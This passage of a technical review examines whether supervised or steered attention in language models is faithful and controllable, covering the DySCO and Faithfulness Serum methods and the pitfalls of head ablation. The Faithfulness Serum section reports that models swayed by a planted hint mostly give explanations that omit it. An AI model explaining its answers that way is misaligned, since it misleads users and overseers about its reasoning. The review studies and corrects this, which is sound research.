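In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) did hold the highlights fixed. They measured sufficiency for the words people had marked, using four small models: BERT, its successor ModernBERT, and the left-to-right models Pythia and GPT-Neo. When reading only the marked words, BERT generally became less confident in the correct label, while ModernBERT generally became more confident.

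The marked words were the same for both models, so the difference must come from how each model uses the rest of the text or how it behaves when that text is missing. Kamp and colleagues suggest calling the measure "contextual impact" instead. On this reading, CERA's lower sufficiency score means that removing the surrounding words now affects the retriever less. The score doesn't by itself show that the attention weights have become better at explaining what the retriever relies on.

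Kamp and colleagues found that models were right more often on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the rest of the text added the most to the marked words, than on the tenth with the lowest. They had expected models to do best on texts where the marked words were enough on their own. The result is partly arithmetic, because a model can lose a lot of confidence in the correct label when the rest of the text is removed only if it was confident in that label to begin with.

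### Highlighting the words that make a post hateful

Eilertsen and colleagues applied a loss to one BERT head in a classifier of hateful and offensive posts, and it changed the highlights far more than CERA's loss did. The table compares their classifier with two from earlier work. A highlight counts as a match if more than half of the words in either it or the human marking are in both.

| Classifier | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
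|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, earlier attention supervision | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The match with people quadrupled, but the two tests of faithfulness disagree. The negative sufficiency score means the classifier became slightly more confident when it read only the highlighted words. On the comprehensiveness test, however, removing those words lowered its confidence a little less than removing the words that ordinary attention highlights. The difference was 0.030, and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.019, so this may not be a real decline, but it shows no improvement. The earlier form of supervision did worse than ordinary attention on both tests.

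Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but in this comparison only the sufficiency score supports that. The comparison also mixes two changes, because the earlier classifiers' attention comes from the last layer, while that of Eilertsen and colleagues comes from a single head in layer 8.

For Portuguese posts, trained attention matched the human markings better than LIME did, and better than SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words. Trained attention had a token F1 of 0.745, while LIME and SHAP scored 0.670 and 0.683 with the same type of classifier trained without the attention loss. But removing the words that LIME and SHAP picked lowered confidence by 0.909 and 0.846, while removing the words with the most trained attention lowered it by only 0.454. The classifiers differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain,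 but here too the more plausible highlights were less comprehensive.

One of their English examples is a post that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The classifier correctly labelled it as harmless, but the trained head gave 0.993 of its attention to the slur. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that supervision may help a model concentrate on relevant features. But to a reader, the highlight suggests the opposite label, and the words that made the post harmless got almost no attention. The training doesn't discourage this, because the attention loss applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful.

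The classifier's accuracy also depended little on what the trained head attended to. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised the weight of the attention loss from 0 to 100, the correlation between the head's attention and the human markings rose from −0.08 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. They got similar results with every head from layer 6 to layer 11. If almost any head can learn to highlight these words with so little effect on accuracy, the highlighting may have little to do with how the classifier decides.

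### Does the classifier rely on different words afterwards?

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training attention changes what classifiers rely on in *BERT, are you paying attention?*. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to judge film reviews, detect hate speech and recognise whether a comment is for or against something. They trained some versions to attend to the words people had marked, and others to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding marked words where possible.

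Training attention on random words often improved accuracy about as much as training it on the marked ones. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan had found a similar effect with irrelevant image regions. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that either kind of attention loss adds noise and so acts as a regulariser. To check, they shuffled the training labels so that there was nothing real to learn. BERT began to memorise the wrong labels after about 100 steps when trained without an attention loss, but not when trained with either loss.

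They also compared the attention weights with SHAP. For each, they measured how likely a marked word is to rank above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. On short extracts from film reviews, adding a KL loss on the marked words raised this figure from 0.49 to 0.83 for attention but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 for SHAP. If the classifier had come to rely more on the marked words, SHAP should have ranked them higher.

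*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reached a similar result with other explanation methods. Classifiers trained to match human markings didn't rely more on the marked words than classifiers trained without the markings.

However, SHAP can miss real changes. In another experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues gave BERT a shortcut by altering some of its 500 training reviews so that sentences ended in exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested BERT on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that negative reviews had the exclamation marks. The table gives F1 scores for the versions of BERT trained with three quarters of the reviews altered.

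| Attention loss | Unaltered reviews | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| KL loss on random words | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| KL loss on marked words | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The marked words clearly helped BERT learn to judge reviews by their content, and random words helped much less. SHAP's rankings didn't reflect this improvement, so the unchanged rankings in the earlier test don't rule out that supervision changed what the classifier relied on.

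But every version still followed the punctuation whenever it was present, hence the zeros in the last column. Suppose BERT reads a negative review full of exclamation marks and calls it positive, while its trained attention puts most of its weight on the word "dreadful". Highlighting that word would look plausible, but BERT would have based its answer on the exclamation marks.

Supervision weakened the shortcut more in DeBERTa. With three quarters of the reviews altered, DeBERTa's F1 on reversed punctuation was 0.05 without an attention loss. An attention loss based on absolute error raised it to 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with marked ones. So supervision can change what a classifier relies on, but it may leave much of its reliance on the shortcut in place.

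Kamp and colleagues also found that the effects depend heavily on the model. They trained their four models on 14 versions of six tasks. Attention supervision raised average F1 on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model, but the improvement was consistent on only five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. Each of these results is based on only three training runs.

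With supervised attention, BERT's F1 rose by 14% at recognising arguments about topics it hadn't seen in training, but by only 1% on familiar topics. This would be expected if supervision taught BERT to rely less on the vocabulary of particular topics. But the gain could also come from added noise, since there was no version trained on random words for comparison.

### Two sentiment datasets with opposite results

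The best evidence that supervision can make attention faithful is among the oldest, and comes from Zhong and colleagues' 2019 experiments on sentiment. They masked each word of a sentence in turn to find the one that most affected the network's confidence. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of decreasing attention weight, before reaching that word.

One dataset contains sentences about one person or thing helping or harming another. Here the reader had to check 8.5 words on average before training and 2.0 after. Training on only 100 marked examples reduced the number to 2.1. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the untrained network attended to "Medicare", while the trained one attended to "hurt". The number also fell from 8.7 to 2.7 when the network's answer was wrong, which matters if the explanation is to help people find mistakes.

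In the other dataset, which covers attitudes reported in the news, people had marked longer phrases. With trained attention, a reader had to check 17 words to find the most influential one. The words ranked above it held 0.69 of the attention, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. Even so, people preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, and judged them equal in the rest. Asking people which highlights best explain an answer would therefore not have revealed that trained attention ranked the most influential word so low.

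In the same year, Strout and colleagues showed people film reviews with the three most heavily weighted sentences highlighted. People preferred the highlights from the classifier trained on human rationales for 43% of the reviews and those from the classifier with ordinary attention for 20%. Both classifiers had classified all of these reviews correctly.

When both classifiers got a review wrong, the supervised one tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the one with ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right answer. Judging by the accuracy figures, there were only nine such reviews, so this is weak evidence. The supervised highlights might still be faithful, since those sentences may have misled the classifier. But they would also make the mistake harder to notice, because a reader would see three sentences that seem to justify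 it. Removing the highlighted sentences would have shown whether the classifier depended on them.

Jayaram and Allaway, in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, trained attention on human markings for a small part of their data. Their attention-based scores were more faithful than those from a common gradient method. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that the training made attention more faithful than before.

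### Plausible highlights from a simple rule

It takes very little knowledge of a model to produce plausible highlights. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of making attention in recurrent networks more plausible:

- Supervision trains the attention on words that people marked.
- Semi-supervision trains it on the output of a simple rule. The rule keeps mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for classification tasks it gives more weight to those that annotators mark often.
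- Regularisation uses no labels. It penalises attention that spreads over many words.

All three made the weights more similar to human markings on at least some of the three datasets. For restaurant reviews, the rule worked better than human markings of the individual texts. The weights were then about as plausible as the rule's own output, which scored 0.65 out of a perfect 1. The rule uses no information about how the network reaches its answer, so the resemblance to human markings can't be evidence of faithfulness.

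Regularisation has a different weakness, which is that the penalty can be too strong. When Nguyen and colleagues set it too high, a network inferring that two children "laying on a rug" are on a rug attended to "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other. F1 on the dataset this example comes from fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

The depth of the network mattered more than the choice of method. Networks with three or five recurrent layers below the attention step were more accurate than those with one, but their attention was less plausible with every method. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the extra layers remove information the attention step needs to tell words apart. They doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible, though Eilertsen and colleagues got a single BERT head to match human markings closely. Nguyen and colleagues measured only plausibility, so their results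 don't show whether any of the three methods made attention more faithful.

### When should faithfulness follow?

Supervision is most likely to make attention faithful when everything the classifier uses has to pass through the supervised weights. In the network of Zhong and colleagues, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the vectors $h_i$ at each position, so its score for a label is

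$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i \,(w \cdot h_i)$$

where $w$ is the vector of classifier weights for that label. Suppose no single $w \cdot h_i$ is larger than $B$ in size. If the marked words hold an attention mass of $M$, all the other positions together can change the score by at most $(1 - M)B$. With a mass of 0.95, that is $0.05B$. Moving the attention therefore limits how much the classifier can take from unmarked positions.

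The limit applies to positions rather than words, because the vector at "hurt" also carries information from its neighbours. A network could therefore attend to "hurt" and still base its answer on "Medicare". Attention is more likely to be faithful if the layers below mix little information between positions, or if the mixed-in information doesn't help with the task.

Transformers don't offer even this guarantee. In the hate-speech classifier, information can bypass the trained head through many others. CERA's loss acts on the last attention step before the output, but by then the special token has collected information in every earlier layer. Training all the attention in a network towards the evidence would close more of these routes, but it may also ruin the model, as MuDAF's collapse with all 1,024 heads suggests.

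The labels also have to mark the words needed to reach the answer. Zhong and colleagues expect their method to work best when the difficulty is finding a few decisive words, such as "hurt". If the answer depends on the way many words combine, as in a sentence with several negations, no set of weights on single words can fully explain it.

Training can make the weights more faithful even when it doesn't change what a model relies on, because the weights then highlight words that already mattered, as in the example of the rude crew. This works only to the extent that the model and the annotators rely on the same words. It is least dependable when a model uses a shortcut or makes a mistake, which is when people most need an explanation.

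Attention supervision can make attention less faithful when a classifier relies on features that annotators didn't mark as evidence. For example, if a classifier relies on unmarked exclamation marks, a faithful head would highlight them, but the loss penalises the head for doing so. Unless training also stops the classifier from relying on exclamation marks, the supervised attention will give a misleading picture of what the classifier uses.

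A loss can reward faithfulness more directly. Kamp and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues (2024) trained attention with losses based on measures such as sufficiency, and got better results than with other ways of guiding a model. A model trained this way would need testing with a different measure, because it could also lower its sufficiency score by learning to answer confidently when given only fragments of text.

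## Can people use trained attention to control what a model relies on?

A ferry company might want two kinds of control over a model that answers questions about its timetables. One is a standing preference, such as using the current timetable whenever an old one is also in the context. The other is a choice for a single request, such as using the old timetable for a historian who wants last winter's departure times.

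The company can set its standing preference directly through attention supervision, because the labels determine what kind of entry the trained heads attend to most. To control a single request, someone has to change the attention weights while the model runs, and that changes the answer only if the output depends on those weights.

In the first ferry example, one head gave the night ferry a weight of 0.644 and the day ferry 0.237. If an operator triples the day ferry's $e^s$, the weights become 0.437 and 0.482, and the head's output favours 09:15. But if the model has also memorised the night ferry's time, and that memory has already added (2, 0) to the running state, the total is (2.437, 0.482) and the answer is still 22:40. Even with all the head's attention on the day ferry, the total would be (2, 1) and the answer would still be 22:40.

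### Taking an entry out of a router's selection

A router gives an operator a simple way to exclude an entry. In MSA, where the router passes 16 documents on to attention, the edit would work like this:

1. The router scores the stored documents as usual.
2. A program sets the unwanted document's score to minus infinity, so the router can't select it.
3. The document in 17th place takes the free slot.
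4. The softmax divides the attention among the new set of documents.

The program has to do this in all 18 layers with routers and in every round of retrieval. It also must not fetch the document's text if the model writes the document's identifier. Nothing in the stored document can then reach the answer, because MSA encodes each document separately, so no other document's keys or values contain information from it. Masking a passage in an ordinary prompt doesn't guarantee this, because the vectors of later passages may already contain information from it. Deleting the passage and running the model again solves that problem.

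Removing a document from the selection takes almost no effort, but it only excludes that document. The model may still have learned the fact in training, or the document that moves up from 17th place may repeat it. Forcing a document into the selection gives even less control, since the heads may give most of their attention to the other 15.

### Raising attention while the model writes

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the attention weights without any training. It starts from a route-planning task in which the prompt lists one-way connections between cities, each city has only one outgoing connection, and the model has to follow four of them to reach a destination. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its query-focused retrieval heads (the QRHead heads described earlier) still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at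 most steps, but the attention mass on it shrank.

DySCO, their method, amplifies what these heads find. It repeats four steps for every token the model writes:

1. The model runs as far as its middle layers, and a program averages the attention of 16 QRHead heads.
2. The program blends this average with the result from the previous token, which counts for 40%.
3. It selects the highest-scoring tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
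4. The model runs again in full, with ln β added to the selected tokens' scores in every head. β is 2 or 2.5.

Adding ln β to a score multiplies $e^s$ by β. If the selected tokens hold an attention mass of $M$ in some head, their new mass is

$$M' = \frac{\beta M}{\beta M + 1 - M}$$

With β at 2.5, an attention mass of 0.10 rises to 0.22, but a mass of 0.01 rises only to 0.025. The ratio of attention between any two selected tokens stays the same. If the program selects both the current timetable and last winter's, this step shifts attention to them from the surrounding text without changing the balance between the two.

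Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with a version that used 16 random heads and another that chose the tokens once and kept them for the whole answer. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on the route task, on LongBench v2, which requires reasoning over long documents, and on InfBench's multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Routes (16,000 tokens) | LongBench v2 (64,000) | InfBench (128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
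| Ordinary generation | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| Random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Fixed tokens | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

On the route task, almost all the gain depended on using the right heads, and most of it depended on reselecting the tokens at each step. On LongBench v2, random heads produced nearly half of the gain, so part of the benefit there depends little on finding the right passage. Ye and colleagues suggest that random heads may carry a weak retrieval signal.

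DySCO barely helps when a model almost always fails without it. With 32,000 tokens of connections, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 1% to 2%, though it raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 21% to 33%. It also helped most when the model reasoned before answering. When Qwen3-8B had to answer LongBench v2 questions directly, DySCO made it slightly worse.

DySCO offers limited control because nobody chooses which entry it strengthens. It strengthens whatever the retrieval heads already favour, even if that is last winter's timetable. An operator could skip the first three steps and add ln β to an entry they choose, but DySCO's accuracy scores don't show that the model's answer would follow that entry. Attention supervision might help, because DySCO would amplify current timetables if the heads were trained to favour them. Ye and colleagues, however, used heads that ordinary training had produced.

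### Steering a written explanation

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, adjust attention to make a model's written explanations more faithful. To check the explanations against a known cause, they asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again in a new conversation with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C, they took the hint to be the cause and asked the model to explain its choice. A faithful explanation has to mention the hint, and most didn't.

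Their method intervenes while the model writes the explanation:

1. A program traces the answer back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides the answer's score among the input tokens. Each token of the question, including the hint, gets a relevance $R_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. At layers 17 to 19, the program adds a multiple of that relevance to the token's attention weight:

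$$a'_i = a_i + \alpha R_i$$

3. It does this again for every token of the explanation.

Alon and colleagues used the largest α that kept the text fluent, which was 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger values made the explanations repetitive. Even these small values can add a lot of attention, because the addition comes after the softmax and the weights no longer have to sum to 1. At an α of 0.06, ten tokens with a relevance of 1 would add 0.6 to a total that was originally 1. Unlike DySCO's multiplication, the addition can also make the model attend to a token that originally had almost no weight.

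The paper tested four kinds of hint, with 1,000 changed answers for each, and reports significantly more faithful explanations across several models, benchmarks and ways of asking. A language model judged whether each explanation relied on the hint and agreed with human raters about 93% of the time.

The method is applied after the model has answered, so it controls what the explanation covers but not what the answer relies on. Relevance propagation supplies the information about what mattered, and attention only carries it into the text. Heads trained on human labels would be a poor substitute for relevance propagation, because annotators mark the evidence a good answer should rest on. They would be unlikely to mark a professor's remark, so if such a remark swayed the answer, the trained heads would steer the explanation away from the real cause.

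### What run-time control costs

DySCO needs no training, but it slows down every answer. With a 100,000-token input, Qwen3-8B wrote 3.6 tokens per second with DySCO and 6.1 without it. The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each new token, but only around 4 to 6% to the total when the model writes 8,000 tokens about a 128,000-token input, because most of the computation goes into reading the input. Ye and colleagues also had to choose β and the selection limits for each model, using one synthetic test.

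The method from Alon and colleagues requires one relevance calculation per answer and one search for α per model. They describe the extra computation as minimal. They also tried adjusting α separately for each explanation, which takes up to 15 rounds, each with a newly written explanation.

Training takes more compute at the start than run-time steering. MSA needed 159 billion tokens of continued pre-training, and MuDAF updates all 8 billion parameters of its model, though INTRA trains only about 164,000. After training, MuDAF's model generates text as fast as before. Steering therefore uses less compute for occasional questions about long documents, but in a busy service its 1.7-fold slowdown could soon use more compute than training. An operator can switch steering off or redirect it for the next request, while changing a trained preference takes new labels and another training run.

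### Testing whether the answer follows

The replacement test described earlier is also the most direct test of control. It measures how often changing 22:40 to 23:10 in the designated entry changes the answer to 23:10. A change to any other answer doesn't count, since any disturbance can cause that. For comparison, changing the day ferry's time should not change the answer about the night ferry.

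A test of run-time steering needs two entries that disagree, such as an old timetable and a new one. Suppose that, over 100 questions, a model answers from the old timetable 10 times without steering, 70 times when a program raises the attention on that timetable, and 30 times when the program gives the same boost to an irrelevant entry of the same length. Steering then produced 60 more answers from the old timetable, but the general disturbance from changing the model's attention could account for 20 of them.

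Blocking tests whether the model relies on its attention to the designated entry, without changing the entry itself. A program sets the attention weights on that entry to zero and rescales the others. For comparison, it does the same to another entry with equal attention mass. The result depends on which tokens' attention the program blocks, because the question's tokens may have already picked up the departure time in an earlier layer.

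The two tests can give different results. If the answer changes to match a replaced fact but barely changes when the attention weights on that entry are blocked, the answer depends on the entry through some other route. People can then control the answer by editing the entry, but not by adjusting those weights.

### How tests on heads go wrong

Researchers who want to know which attention heads matter usually switch some off and see what the model can no longer do. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined this procedure in GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads, and found three ways it can give misleading results.

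One mistake is to apply the zero after the heads' outputs have been mixed. A layer joins these outputs end to end, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Switching off the first head before the mixing gives (1, −1). Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives (0, 2), which removes only part of the first head's contribution and also removes part of the second's.

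Huang found this mistake in existing code. On a task where the model had to repeat a sequence of four words, the heads' effects measured with the wrong method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured with the correct one. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

Another problem is that accuracy can miss the effect of switching off a head. GPT-2 small got 0% of simple additions right, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but switching off a head could make it much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

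The third problem is missing controls. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of these heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The five heads clearly mattered for copying, but switching them off also hurt addition. The difference between the harm to copying and the harm to addition wasn't reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Without the addition task as a control, it would have been easy to conclude that the five heads were specific to copying.

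Even a careful ablation has limits. Setting a head's output to exactly zero gives later layers an input that never occurred in training, and that unfamiliar input may cause part of the damage. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a milder version that replaces the head's output with its average. They also point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect. This could easily happen in a model like MuDAF's, where training improves several heads at the same task.

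A head's attention can also predict behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one that counted opening and closing brackets and one that checked that they were properly nested. Attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule a model would apply to new strings on which the rules disagreed. But switching off the heads with these patterns showed that some had been suppressing the rule they predicted. Strengthening such a head to encourage the rule might therefore suppress it further.

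### Removing memories and blocking evidence

Two recent experiments on models without attention supervision seem to conflict on how much attention reveals. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out tasks such as heating a mug in a simulated house. Each agent gets a memory, a record of a similar task divided into one-step segments. With this memory, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the household tasks rose from 41.8 to 70.9.

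Hong and colleagues identified the heads that attended most to useful parts of the memory, then ranked the memory segments by how much attention the top five heads gave them. Removing the top fifth of the segments hurt the agent far more than removing the bottom fifth, which had little effect. Masking the top heads also removed much of the benefit of having a memory, while masking random heads made little difference. The comparison between segments is imperfect because attention mass favours long segments, so removing the top fifth may remove more text.

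They then used attention to decide how to edit the memory. If the agent attended to the right segment and still made a mistake, a language model corrected that segment. If the agent overlooked it, the language model made it more prominent, and if another segment drew attention away, it rewrote both. A program kept an edit only if the agent did better on a second attempt. The score rose from 70.9 to 81.3, compared with 77.6 when the language model edited without the attention data. The version without attention also skipped a second round of analysis, so the attention data may not account for the whole difference. Still, using attention weights to decide how to change the text is a practical form of control.

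Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, got a less encouraging result. They had models answer a question, withdrew one of the facts they had been given, and asked again. In one set, based on the bAbI tests, a model reads that Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden. Withdrawing the second report should change the answer from the garden to the kitchen, while withdrawing the first should leave it unchanged.

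Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the correct final answers, with no loss term for attention. The middle layers of several models then attended more to the evidence. To see whether the answers depended on this attention, Park and colleagues blocked it from the last few tokens of the withdrawal notice, the repeated question or the whole input. The table shows the results for bAbI questions whose answer should change, with changes in percentage points.

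| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing blocked | 61.6% | 99.6% |
| Evidence blocked | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| Evidence and first answer blocked | −17.2 | −9.8 |

Models that paid more attention to the evidence were thus less sensitive to losing it. This pattern is clearest on bAbI. On the two sets of logic problems, blocking the evidence changed accuracy by at most about two points, both before and after fine-tuning.

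Park and colleagues suggest that the information may have taken routes they didn't block, or that the models had learned regularities of the task. The problem Huang describes may also contribute. A model that gets 99.6% right is probably confident in most of its answers and could lose much of that confidence before any answer changed. Log probabilities would show whether the fine-tuned models were really less sensitive.

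The experiments conflict less than they appear to because they remove different things. Hong and colleagues deleted segments from the prompt, so those segments could not affect the answer by any route. Park and colleagues left the evidence in the prompt and blocked attention to it from only a few tokens. An entry can be essential to an answer even when the attention weights at those tokens hardly matter.

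Hong and colleagues' result is encouraging, but it may not hold for models with attention supervision. They chose heads that already attended to useful memories, and ordinary training had shaped those heads only through their effect on the output. An attention loss can put weight on a labelled segment whether or not the model uses it. A high weight is therefore weaker evidence of use after supervision than before, so the removal test has to be run again on the supervised model.

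Park and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat a rise in attention mass as a gain in control. But training attention can also increase control, since EASE's answers became more sensitive to blocking after training. Until a blocking test shows which case applies, an operator who needs a supervised model to stop using a document should delete it from the context instead of lowering the document's attention weights.
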